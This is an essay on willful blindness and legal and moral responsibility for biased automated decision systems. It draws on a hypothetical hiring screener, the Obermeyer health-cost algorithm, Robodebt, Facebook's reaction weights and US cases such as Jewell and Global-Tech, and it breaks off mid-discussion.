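# Willful blindness and responsibility for automated decisions

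## What willful blindness means when a system makes the decisions

Willful blindness is a legal doctrine that treats a person who suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it as having known it. A typical example is a courier who carries a sealed package across a border and deliberately doesn't ask what is in it. Many organisations now raise a similar problem by letting software decide whom to hire, treat, pay or advertise to, often without anyone checking what the software favours.

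Suppose an employer buys a hiring screener, a program that scores job applications. The vendor trained it on old personnel records to predict which applicants will still be in the job after two years, and the employer interviews only the high scorers. A month in, the head of recruitment notices that hardly any Black applicants reach an interview, though plenty apply. She suspects the screener is the cause. A test would take a few days, but she does not order one, and the employer keeps using the screener. Her suspicion is correct. The screener marks Black applicants down, and some of them lose jobs they would otherwise have got.

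What is the employer responsible for, and to whom? It can say, truthfully, that it did not know. How far that gets it depends on who is asking and on what exactly it failed to know. (Whether a company suspects whatever its head of recruitment suspects is a hard question in its own right. Assume for now that it does.)

### Objectives, proxies and what the model learned

An automated decision is one that software makes, or one that a person makes based on the software's output. The California Civil Rights Department's *CRD Automated Decision Regulations Initial Statement* (2024), which accompanied proposed employment rules, covers both cases. It defines an automated-decision system as a process that "makes decisions or facilitates human decision-making" affecting applicants or employees. An employer's system can therefore meet this definition even when people conduct the interviews.

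An objective is the quantity that a system's builders set it to maximise or minimise. For the screener it is prediction error: training adjusts the model until its guesses about which past employees stayed two years match the records as closely as possible. The employer wanted good staff, not two-year stays for their own sake, but a computer cannot measure "good" directly, so the employer used retention as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a firm that wants personable salespeople but cannot measure personability, so it settles for predicting sales figures. Two-year retention is not a very good proxy for a good employee, since a mediocre worker with no other offers will stay while a rival firm hires away the excellent one.

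Discrimination lawyers also use "proxy" to mean a neutral-looking fact about a person, such as a postcode, that correlates with race or sex. The two uses are easy to confuse because a screening system can involve both.

The third term is the learned objective, the one a trained model actually pursues, which may differ from the objective its builders trained it on. Training rewards a model for using any regularity that fits the records, and the builders do not choose which one. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes a real case close to the example. Evolv, a company whose tool estimated which employees would quit, found that the distance between a person's home and the workplace was one of the best predictors. It also recognised that distance could track race in cities with segregated housing, and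 it removed the factor. According to the testimony, other companies continued to use it. *Data Driven Discrimination* likewise concludes from a similar finding that a hiring algorithm that relied on distance would probably have a racially disproportionate impact.

Suppose the employer's screener also gives heavy weight to how close applicants live to the office. Its objective is still retention, but in practice it selects people who live nearby. The two are nearly the same as long as the records come from offices with miserable commutes. At a firm whose staff work from home, distance would no longer be a good guide to who stays, yet the same screener would still select people who live close to a building they never visit. This example only loosely illustrates a learned objective, because a statistical model with a heavy weight on one variable does not pursue anything in a rich sense. The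 idea applies better to more capable systems. Still, the example shows that an employer can know the stated objective without knowing what its screener selects for.

Because Evolv had looked, it had to decide what to do about what it found, a decision the employer in the example has arranged to avoid.

### The ladder of mental states

Lawyers grade wrongdoing partly by the wrongdoer's state of mind. The best-known grading is in the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures. The definitions below follow UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, a selection of its provisions. The Code has four mental states: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that they run from most to least culpable, and that the drafters wanted them to replace older words like "maliciously" and "wickedly",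 which had no fixed meaning. The Code also allows liability without any of these mental states, which it calls absolute liability, where a legislature plainly intended it.

The Code concerns crimes, and discriminatory hiring in the United States is mostly a civil wrong, so the ladder is used here only to compare degrees of blame. In the comparison that follows, the harm stays fixed, with the same applicants losing the same interviews, and one fact changes at a time.

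An employer who buys a screening system because it will keep Black applicants out acts with purpose, the most culpable mental state, since that result is the employer's "conscious object". Barocas and Selbst call this use of data "masking". They regard it as the smaller worry because discrimination is already so hard to prove that a bigoted employer would gain little by paying for an elaborate system to hide it.

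Suppose the employer only wants staff who stay, but it has run the test, read the result and kept using the screener. It then acts knowingly, because it is aware of what the screener does and practically certain of what will follow.

Without the test, this is a case of recklessness. The head of recruitment has seen the shortlists, thinks there is a serious chance that the screener is at fault, and carries on because it is the busy season. The Code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave.

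If the shortlists are just as lopsided but nobody notices or wonders why, the employer is at most negligent, meaning that it should have been aware of the risk but was not. Under the Code, even negligence requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, which is more than a civil court would normally require before finding a firm negligent.

In the least blameworthy case, the employer hired competent testers before launch and kept monitoring afterwards, but no reasonable check would have found the fault. The employer may still be liable for the harm, but it had no culpable state of mind.

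The employer as first described does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It is aware of the risk, as recklessness requires, but it also chooses to leave the question open when it could easily settle it. The doctrine of willful blindness treats such an employer as knowing rather than merely reckless. The Code reaches a similar result by counting a person as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. Courts also have their own tests. Under any of these tests, much depends on how strong the suspicion was, and a passing doubt about one week's shortlist might amount to no more than negligence.

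Under the Code, ignorance is a defence only if it negates the mental state that the offence requires. A higher mental state always satisfies a requirement for a lower one, and where a statute names no mental state, recklessness is enough. Together, these three provisions mean that not looking can help the employer only against an offence that requires knowledge or purpose. If the offence requires only recklessness, admitting that it suspected a problem but never checked would help to prove the case against it.

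### Four ways of not knowing

The ladder sorts attitudes to the harm. It is also worth sorting the ignorance itself, by how the employer came to be in it.

Some ignorance is unavoidable. Passi and Barocas describe a case where the training data and the test data carry the same mistaken labels, so the performance figures look fine and even a diligent tester cannot tell from them when the model is wrong. The market also makes it hard for employers to investigate the tools they buy. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) counts over 250 commercial AI tools for human resources, and describes employers who depend on vendors but cannot assess how the models were trained. A small firm may have no way to find out why its screener scores people as it does, but it can still find out whom the screener rejects. That requires no access to the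 model, only a record of who applied, which groups they belong to and who got through. So an employer that pleads the opacity of the software has often not explained why it didn't check whom the software rejected.

An employer is carelessly ignorant if the question never occurred to it but should have. It is recklessly ignorant if it realises it may be missing something important and doesn't bother to look, and willfully ignorant if it chooses not to know. The line between the last two is fine, but a rough test may help. If the vendor emailed the head of recruitment a full breakdown of scores by race, free of charge, she would open the attachment if she had merely been reckless and delete it if she had been willfully ignorant.

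Catholic moral theology has long drawn similar distinctions. Invincible ignorance, which a person could not have removed by reasonable diligence, excuses entirely. Vincible ignorance, which reasonable diligence would have removed, does not excuse entirely, and theologians divided it further. Making some effort, but not enough, may reduce a person's guilt, while making almost none reduces it little or not at all. Deliberately fostered ignorance, which theologians called affected ignorance, can increase guilt. This is harsher than modern willful blindness, which treats the ignorant person as equally guilty as someone who knew, but not more so.

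Contemporary philosophers disagree more about the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes John, who presses what he thinks is a light switch and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John had no way of knowing, he has an excuse. If he had earlier thrown away the operating booklet without reading it, most philosophers think the excuse fails, at least in part. Holly Smith calls throwing away the booklet a "benighting act", an act or omission by which a person causes his own later ignorance, and the employer's failure to order the test is another example.

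But if John needs awareness to be blameworthy for pressing the button, then presumably he also needs it to be blameworthy for discarding the booklet. The search for an act he knew was wrong then moves back a step, and perhaps further. Wieland (2020) describes two rival responses in *Ethics of ignorance*. Volitionists accept the awareness requirement and hold people culpable for ignorance only if they were aware that they ought to have informed themselves better. Attributionists hold them culpable whenever the ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern.

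Volitionists and attributionists disagree about the careless employer. A volitionist has to excuse a firm that never thought of testing, unless it knowingly let its standards slip earlier. An attributionist can blame the firm for not caring enough to think of it. They disagree much less about the willful employer. If the head of recruitment knew that she ought to order the test, she meets the volitionist's condition for blame. The attributionist can blame her too, because a person who would rather not learn that she is turning away Black applicants shows them little concern.

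### Four kinds of answerability

"Responsible" covers several things, and not looking may defeat one of them while leaving the rest untouched.

An employer's defence that it did not know is most likely to succeed against a criminal charge, because the prosecution normally has to prove a mental state for each material element of the offence. If the offence requires knowledge, and the court does not treat willful blindness as knowledge, an employer that was only willfully blind is acquitted.

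Civil liability is owed to the people harmed, and much of it does not require knowledge. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) notes that employers bear ultimate legal responsibility for their hiring decisions under Title VII, the main federal statute against employment discrimination. A rejected applicant can claim disparate impact, meaning that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, without showing that anybody intended it. The employer may respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Mayer Brown's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025) describes state rules that expressly apply the same idea to automated systems. The developer of a screening tool may also be a defendant, along with the employer that uses it. *Operational Agency* (2026) discusses a pending case in which applicants are suing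 the software company Workday over the alleged impact of its screening tools by race and age, among other grounds.

An employer's ignorance can still matter here. An applicant can defeat the business-necessity defence by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed and that the employer "refuses" to use it. Barocas and Selbst point out that this test is awkward when the employer bought a packaged product and has no access to its workings. It is hard for an employer to refuse an alternative it was in no position to identify.

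Agencies impose regulatory penalties, often for failing to do something a rule requires, whether or not the failure caused harm. According to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), California's rules require employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years. An employer that discards the data sooner breaks the rule even if its screening system is faultless. Similarly, if a rule requires a system to be tested, failing to test it is itself a violation.

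Moral blame doesn't require an agency, a court or proof, and the rejected applicants have the most reason to press it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Gideon Rosen's example of Dorfman, who puts arsenic in his wife's tea. He believes it is arsenic, but he bought it from a notorious liar who usually sells sugar, so he lacks adequate grounds for his belief and does not strictly know it. Nobody would blame him less for that. If the head of recruitment had already made up her mind about the screener, the missing test doesn't reduce her blame either. If she only suspected, philosophers disagree about whether she is just as blameworthy as someone who knew, a claim known as the equal culpability thesis.

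## How a system's real target goes unexamined

Several other people had a chance to find out what the screener selected for, most of them with little effort, before the lopsided shortlists reached the head of recruitment. A system's target, which is what it steers decisions towards in practice, takes shape in five steps. The organisation states a purpose, someone chooses a proxy for it, engineers write the proxy into code as an objective, a model learns something from the data, and staff act on the output. The target can shift at each step, so someone who identified it correctly at one step may be wrong about it at the next.

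### From stated purpose to daily use

The employer's stated purpose was to hire good staff. Any executive involved in the purchase could have asked what "good" meant in a single meeting. People tend to skip this question because a vague answer sounds complete. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a team lead at a health organisation who calls a piece of software a "risk engine". When a colleague asks which variable it predicts, the lead is confused and answers "risk". A stated purpose can also differ from what managers really want. An employer that says it wants good staff may mostly want to spend less on recruitment, in which case two-year retention is a fairly good target.

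The proxy is usually in the sales material. In the playbook's example, the colleague reads the developer's promotional documents and learns that "risk" means a patient's health care costs over the next year. Brookings calls what a system should predict its ideal target and what it does predict its actual target. Bias that results from a gap between the two is called "label choice bias", where the label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Finding the label might take only an afternoon, but recognising what is wrong with it takes someone who knows the field. A long-serving personnel manager, for instance, might remember that Black employees used to leave one department within a year because of how its managers treated them. A model trained to predict retention from the firm's records would then count that mistreatment against the next Black applicant.

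To build the objective, the vendor's engineers had to turn "stayed two years" into a column of ones and zeros. Suppose the old personnel system closed an employee's file during a long parental leave and opened a new one when she returned. The code would record her as having left. An engineer could discover this in an hour by reading the code that fills the column, but the employer could discover it only if its contract gave it access to that code. The vendor would still advertise the system as predicting two-year retention, and everyone there might believe it did.

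It is harder to tell what the model learned because nobody wrote it down, as with the screener that favoured people who lived near the office. Anyone who has the scores, the later outcomes and the applicants' race can compare them in a few days. The comparison shows whom the model favours, but often not why. With language models, even careful testing may not reveal an objective.

Finally, staff may not use the output as its makers intended. The vendor may have sold the screener as an aid to judgement, but if recruiters interview only from the top of the list, they reject everyone else on the score alone. A manager could check by comparing the scores with the interview lists. She might instead find that recruiters ignore the scores, in which case even a thorough test of the model would reveal little about who gets hired.

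### The health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a wrong target is the commercial software that *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined, which hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The programme offered dedicated nurses and additional appointments to people with complex health needs. The software scored patients using the previous year's insurance claims. It automatically qualified those above the 97th percentile for enrolment and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

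The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, which outsiders rarely get, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared Black and White patients with the same score, who should have been about equally sick if the score measured need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. The researchers also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

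The software did not use race as an input. It predicted total medical spending accurately for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. The researchers point to barriers to care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination as likely reasons. Because the software predicted cost, it understated Black patients' needs relative to those of White patients. A hospital that tested the accuracy of its cost predictions separately by race would have found almost nothing wrong.

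To test how much the choice of proxy mattered, the researchers trained new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black in the model that predicted total cost and 26.7% Black in the model that predicted active chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost model. This loss matters if the aim is to save money, but little if it is to help the sickest patients.

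Doctors had the last chance to correct the scores, but they changed little. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, which is not statistically significantly different from the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each score band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The finding came from one hospital, but the manufacturer confirmed it by repeating the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the new label, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

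Within days of the study's publication, New York officials told UnitedHealth Group, which owned the software, to show that it was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). UnitedHealth replied that the study had found the cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, and it shows that the company knew the model's objective. The question left unexamined was how far cost differed from need for Black patients.

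Nothing in the study suggests that anyone suspected the problem and chose not to look into it. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice of target and note that non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies also chose it. By the distinctions drawn earlier, this looks like careless ignorance at most. The same choice would be harder to excuse now. In later work with dozens of organisations, the playbook team found that systems with the wrong target were far more common than systems that had the right target but predicted it badly for some groups. SCAN Health Plan's slides about that work list a more basic problem as a common finding: "no one knows what's being used".

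Checking a label for bias also takes less data than it used to. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that picked out the less biased label using only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. Someone still has to think of the better label, since the method can only choose among the labels it is given.

### Facebook's reaction weights

The target of Facebook's news feed, for example, shifted in the code. The company ranked posts by the interactions it expected them to produce, and gave each kind of interaction a numerical weight. From 2018 its stated purpose was to encourage "meaningful social interactions". But internal documents disclosed in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former employee, showed that since 2017 the code had counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. A post that made people angry could therefore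 outrank one that they liked.

Anyone on Facebook's ranking team could look up the weight given to reactions, but finding out what it did took research. In 2019, the company's own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight in stages and set it to zero for anger in 2020. Ignorance does not explain the time between the finding and that last change.

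### Practices that produce ignorance

Organisations often fail to examine a system's real target even when someone there could do it. *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer, 2022) separates two causes: how strongly people want not to know, and how hard it is to find out. In its example of an investment bank after the 2008 financial crisis, a new trader who sells complicated mortgage securities would struggle to work out how risky they are, while a senior partner could work it out but may prefer not to. The employer with the untested screener is in the partner's position, because it could get an answer within a few days.

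Alvesson and colleagues also doubt that the wish not to know usually comes from a plan at the top. They think people more often decide that a question is not their job, or that asking it would hurt their careers. The paper offers a framework and illustrations but does not measure how common this is. Still, it suggests looking at ordinary working practices before looking for a conspiracy. Five of these practices matter most for automated systems.

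Vendor secrecy is one reason a system's real target goes unexamined. A vendor may have a legitimate interest in hiding its methods from competitors, but secrecy can suit the buyer too, because a buyer with no right to inspect the system never has to deal with what an inspection might find. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. The hospitals had their own records of who developed sepsis, so they could have run much the same test without seeing the model's code.

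The review also explains that doctors did not notice because they saw alerts one patient at a time, and nobody can judge an error rate that way. This is a mild case of dividing knowledge between people so that none of them sees the pattern. Hormio, in *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting*, imagines a spy ring in which one member knows the target, another the method and a third the time and place. They can carry out the mission although none of them knows what it is. In a hiring department, the vendor's engineer may know the label, the recruiter may know who gets interviews, and the lawyer may know what the statute forbids. Unless the three talk, nobody knows that the firm is breaking the law.

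A third practice is not collecting the data that a test needs. An employer that keeps no record of applicants' race cannot calculate how often the screener rejects Black applicants. People who defend this as fair confuse using race to make decisions with using it to check those decisions for bias. The health algorithm did not use race as an input, and researchers could detect its bias only because the hospital had recorded patients' race. There are good reasons not to collect sensitive data, privacy above all, but an organisation that relies on them should be able to say how else it would notice discrimination.

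The other two practices involve lawyers. An organisation can ask for legal advice and leave the answer in draft, so that it can keep saying the question is unsettled. It can also route research through its legal department. In the United States, attorney-client privilege allows a party to withhold from its opponents in court communications made to obtain legal advice. Lawyers have proper reasons to review research, such as protecting participants, but a lawyer whose job is to limit the company's legal risk may also prefer that a damaging study never begin.

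All five can come about innocently, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they did. Hormio accepts that large organisations must divide knowledge, and asks whether their reasons for doing so would satisfy objective outsiders. Timing is also evidence. The employer's decision to stop recording race means little if it was made ten years ago for privacy reasons, but a good deal if it was made the week after the head of recruitment saw the shortlists. Selectivity is evidence too, as when an employer gets detailed accuracy figures from its vendor but pleads trade secrecy when someone asks for rejection rates by race. None of this proves a motive, and people can have two motives at once.

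According to Hormio, an organisation may not be to blame if it caused harm because it had unintentionally scattered its knowledge. But it should then examine how it is set up, and it is negligent if it doesn't.

### Robodebt

Several of these practices appear together in Robodebt, a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services developed to find and recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's summary of the public inquiry's final report, explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". The department spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

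Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including those in which she truthfully reported earning nothing. The system would then bill her for an overpayment she never received. Its stated purpose was to recover real overpayments, but it calculated debts using averaged income as a proxy. Because the the calculation was simple arithmetic rather than something a model had learned, anyone who checked it could have seen what the system was targeting.

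Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, recounts that in 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director, had reservations about the robodebt proposal because nobody had tested it with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". A director shared her concerns but felt too short of time to hold it back. APRA notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government continued with it until November 2019.

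In 2018 the Department of Social Services, a separate department responsible for welfare policy, asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. InQueensland's *If legal advice isn't what the government wants to hear* (2022) reports that witnesses described the draft advice as potentially "catastrophic" for the scheme and that, on the evidence, the department took no steps to finalise it. The New Daily (2023) reports that the ombudsman also wrote to the department that year, saying that the legality of averaging was uncertain and that only parliament or a senior court could settle it. It adds that Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes remarked during the hearings on a "certain passivity" among the government's lawyers.

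Lawyers Weekly quotes the commission's conclusion that if Social Services had disclosed the draft in August 2018, Human Services should have gone to the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, earlier than it did. Human Services sought the Solicitor-General's opinion in August 2019. It learned in September that debts based solely on averaging had no proper legal basis, but did not tell Social Services for six weeks. The commission found that Human Services should have done so urgently.

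Splitting policy and payments between two departments is ordinary division of labour, but withholding advice that the other department is taking people's money unlawfully goes beyond that, whatever the motive. The draft is harder to classify because busy offices leave many documents unfinished. This one is suspicious because it gave an unfavourable answer to the most important question about the scheme.

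Later and parallel proceedings addressed different questions. In 2021, a federal judge approving a class action settlement saw little evidence before him that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. The commission's hearings then brought out much more evidence, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) considered whether the conduct of six people referred to it met the statutory definition of corruption. That question is separate from whether the government had avoided finding out whether the scheme was lawful, because an official can leave advice unread without being corrupt.

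### The allegations about Meta's research

In September 2025, two former researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on harm to children in virtual reality. They alleged that after Haugen's disclosures, company lawyers screened and sometimes blocked sensitive studies, and that managers discouraged researchers from gathering evidence that children under 13 were using Meta's headsets. Meta denies the allegations. If they are true, the company combined two of the practices described above, legal control of research and not collecting the data.

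Meta called the claims a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety and well-being, in its virtual reality division since 2022. It also said privacy rules require companies to delete data from children under 13 if no parent has consented. That could be a legitimate reason to delete a particular recording, but it would be a weaker reason for not finding out how many young children use the product, which a company could estimate with parents' consent.

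A second allegation comes from US school districts suing Meta. In a court filing made public in November 2025, they claimed that in 2020 the company cancelled a study after early results showed that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. This objection is serious because participants knew they had given up Facebook, and many would have expected to feel better. But a company that wanted the answer could have designed a better study, so what Meta did next matters more than whether this one had flaws.

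The dispute continued into 2026, when juries returned verdicts against Meta. A verdict on liability does not by itself establish why the company stopped or limited a particular study, and neither does the number of studies it approved. A company can fund 180 studies and still block one because it fears the findings. It can also cancel a flawed study for the reason it gives. Records from the time of each decision would be better evidence, especially if they show what the lawyers expected the research to find.

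## When courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge

An employer's reasons for not testing its screener matter in court only if some rule attaches consequences to them. Where a law punishes only people who act knowingly, that rule is willful blindness, which American judges developed in cases about a drug courier, a landlord and a deep fryer. Most real employment discrimination law does not require knowledge, so to apply the rule to the screener, suppose a hypothetical statute makes it an offence for an employer to use a selection tool knowing that it marks applicants down by race.

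### Jewell and the high-probability rule

A man named Jewell and a friend met a stranger called Ray in a bar in Tijuana. Ray offered to sell them marijuana, then offered them $100 to drive a car across the border to Los Angeles. The friend refused because, he later testified, it "didn't sound right". Jewell took the car. He checked the glove box, the trunk and under the front seat. He noticed a gap in the trunk that he could not explain, but he looked no further. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat. According to a drug agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car, but since he hadn't found anything, he assumed the border officers wouldn't either.

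In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit upheld Jewell's conviction under federal law that made it a crime to knowingly import or possess marijuana. The trial judge had told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth.

The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable, a claim that philosophers still dispute. It also observed that people ordinarily say they know things they are less than certain of, so a person can act "knowingly" while aware only that a fact is highly probable. The judges also worried that drug traffickers would exploit a rule requiring positive knowledge, since many couriers can truthfully swear that they never learned what they were carrying.

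Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented with three colleagues. He accepted that a properly instructed jury could have convicted Jewell, but objected that this jury could convict him for wanting not to know, without considering how likely he thought it was that the car contained drugs. Kennedy gave the example of a child in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may intend to carry it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he thinks it very likely contains drugs. Kennedy also objected that the judge had not told the jury to acquit if Jewell actually believed the car contained no drugs. And he thought it wrong in principle to convict someone who was truly ignorant under a statute that requires knowledge, however blameworthy the ignorance.

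Kennedy preferred the Model Penal Code's high-probability rule, with its exception for people who actually believe the opposite. The majority relied on the same rule and conceded that the jury should have heard it more directly. Unlike the jury's instruction, the Code's rule does not mention avoidance. So if the head of recruitment thinks it highly probable that the screener marks Black applicants down, and does not actually believe otherwise, under the Code she knows it, whether or not she avoided testing it.

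The Model Penal Code limits this rule to existing facts. Its commentary, which the Ninth Circuit reprinted, excludes the results of a defendant's conduct because they are still in the future when he acts. For results, the Code requires practical certainty. The screening model's practice of marking Black applicants down is an existing fact, so awareness of a high probability would be enough. A particular applicant's loss of a job in March is a result, so the Code would require practical certainty. A prosecutor would therefore have an easier time with the invented statute, which forbids using a tool with a known defect, than with one that forbids knowingly causing someone to lose a job.

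### The landlord who did not drive past

Nicholas Janis, a gambler, owned two houses on one lot outside Chicago. In 1982 he rented the smaller one to Richard Merino, a bookmaker he knew, supposedly for a recently divorced friend. Merino's gambling ring used the house to take bets by telephone. Prosecutors charged Janis with aiding the ring, which required proof that he knew what the house was for. The jury heard what American lawyers call the ostrich instruction, which allowed them to infer that he knew if he had a strong suspicion and avoided confirming it for fear of what he would learn.

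In *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990), the Seventh Circuit held that the judge should not have given this instruction, and it ordered a new trial for Janis. The government had pointed out that the house stood a short way down a side street from the road Janis took to work, so he could easily have driven by to see what was going on. Judge Richard Posner replied that this showed only a lack of curiosity, and that ostriches "are not merely careless birds", since they are popularly believed to bury their heads. The case would have been different if the house had stood on the main road and Janis had changed his route to avoid seeing it.

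Posner allowed for a case in between, where the effort to avoid knowledge is mental, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". His example was a man called Josefik, who must have believed that some scotch was stolen and resolutely refused to find out for sure. Posner saw no evidence that Janis had made either kind of effort. He did not explain how a jury should tell an effort of will from indifference, which is difficult because in both cases the person does not investigate.

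### The copied deep fryer

The Supreme Court took up the doctrine in a patent dispute over deep fryers. SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought an SEB fryer locally, with no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any American patents, without telling him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying he had found no infringement. Pentalpha sold its fryers to an American company, Sunbeam, which undercut SEB's prices.

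In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company is liable for inducing others to infringe a patent only if it knows that their acts infringe, and that willful blindness satisfies this requirement. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the Court had never held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and the new standard could extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

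The lower court had used a looser test, which asked whether Pentalpha had been deliberately indifferent to a known risk that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk may be small, while willful blindness requires belief in a high probability. The doctrine also requires active efforts to avoid knowing, and a person can be indifferent without making any. The justices wanted to distinguish willful blindness from recklessness and negligence by limiting it to people who can almost be said to have actually known. The looser test would probably have applied to any manufacturer that realised some patent might cover its product and sold it anyway.

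Pentalpha lost even under the stricter test. It thought the fryer was good enough to copy. Its chief executive, himself a named inventor on numerous US patents, knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack US patent markings. He also didn't tell the company's lawyer that the fryer was a copy. The Court could not imagine why he would withhold this except to manufacture plausible deniability.

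Kennedy dissented alone, on much the same ground as in Jewell thirty-five years earlier. He wrote that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not broaden a statute by analogy. A manufacturer may see a high probability that a product infringes and still conclude that it does not. The Model Penal Code expressly protects someone who reaches that conclusion. The Supreme Court's two requirements do not mention this protection, but the Ninth Circuit's model criminal jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, still does.

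### Evidence that the employer believed it

None of these opinions defines "high probability" numerically. The relevant belief is the head of recruitment's own (still assuming that her beliefs count as the employer's), and a court would have to infer it from what she saw and did.

A complaint from one rejected applicant would show little, since rejected applicants often feel unfairly treated. Thirty complaints in a month describing the same pattern would show more, provided she read them. If she had read published findings that some retention models disadvantage Black applicants because of where they live, she had reason to think that hers might too, but this would show only that she knew of a risk. A finding about the same vendor's product would be stronger evidence. The best evidence would usually be a written warning from an employee who had counted the shortlists, because it concerns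 this screener and shows when she heard about the problem.

Suppose the warning shows that 100 of last month's 400 applicants were Black, but only one of the 40 people interviewed was. If the 40 had been chosen at random, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in 5,000 months, so chance is a poor explanation. But the screener might not be the cause, because most of the Black applicants could have applied for a post that the employer had already filled. To meet the belief requirement, she must have thought it highly probable that the screener itself was marking Black applicants down.

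The defendant must also have suspected the particular fact that the law requires them to know. In United States v. Macias (2015), the Seventh Circuit reversed a bus operator's drug conspiracy conviction. He had helped move large amounts of cash to Mexico but testified that he thought the money came from illegal immigration. An employer that suspects only that its screener is inaccurate is in a similar position.

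Courts can also infer what a defendant suspected from what other people concluded. At Janis's trial, a fellow gambler testified that he had thought it possible the house was taking bets. The Seventh Circuit allowed the testimony because Janis knew the same facts, or knew them better, and so had probably drawn the same inference. If two recruiters looked at the shortlists and both blamed the screener, a jury could infer that their manager did too.

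The employer's best reply is that she believed the vendor's claim that the screener was free of bias. If she really did, then under the Code she did not know it was biased. But Pentalpha also had a reassuring letter, from a lawyer from whom it had withheld relevant information. A vendor that has never seen the employer's shortlists cannot explain them, and a manager who asked for its assurance while withholding the shortlists would have done roughly the same thing as Pentalpha.

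### Whether declining to test is an action

The avoidance requirement is harder to apply because the head of recruitment simply did not order a test. On one reading, that is an omission, so the employer is not willfully blind. The Supreme Court required deliberate actions, and it faulted the lower court for a standard that did not call for active efforts to avoid knowing. Janis could have found out by turning down a side street, and the head of recruitment could have found out within a few days, but neither did anything to avoid finding out.

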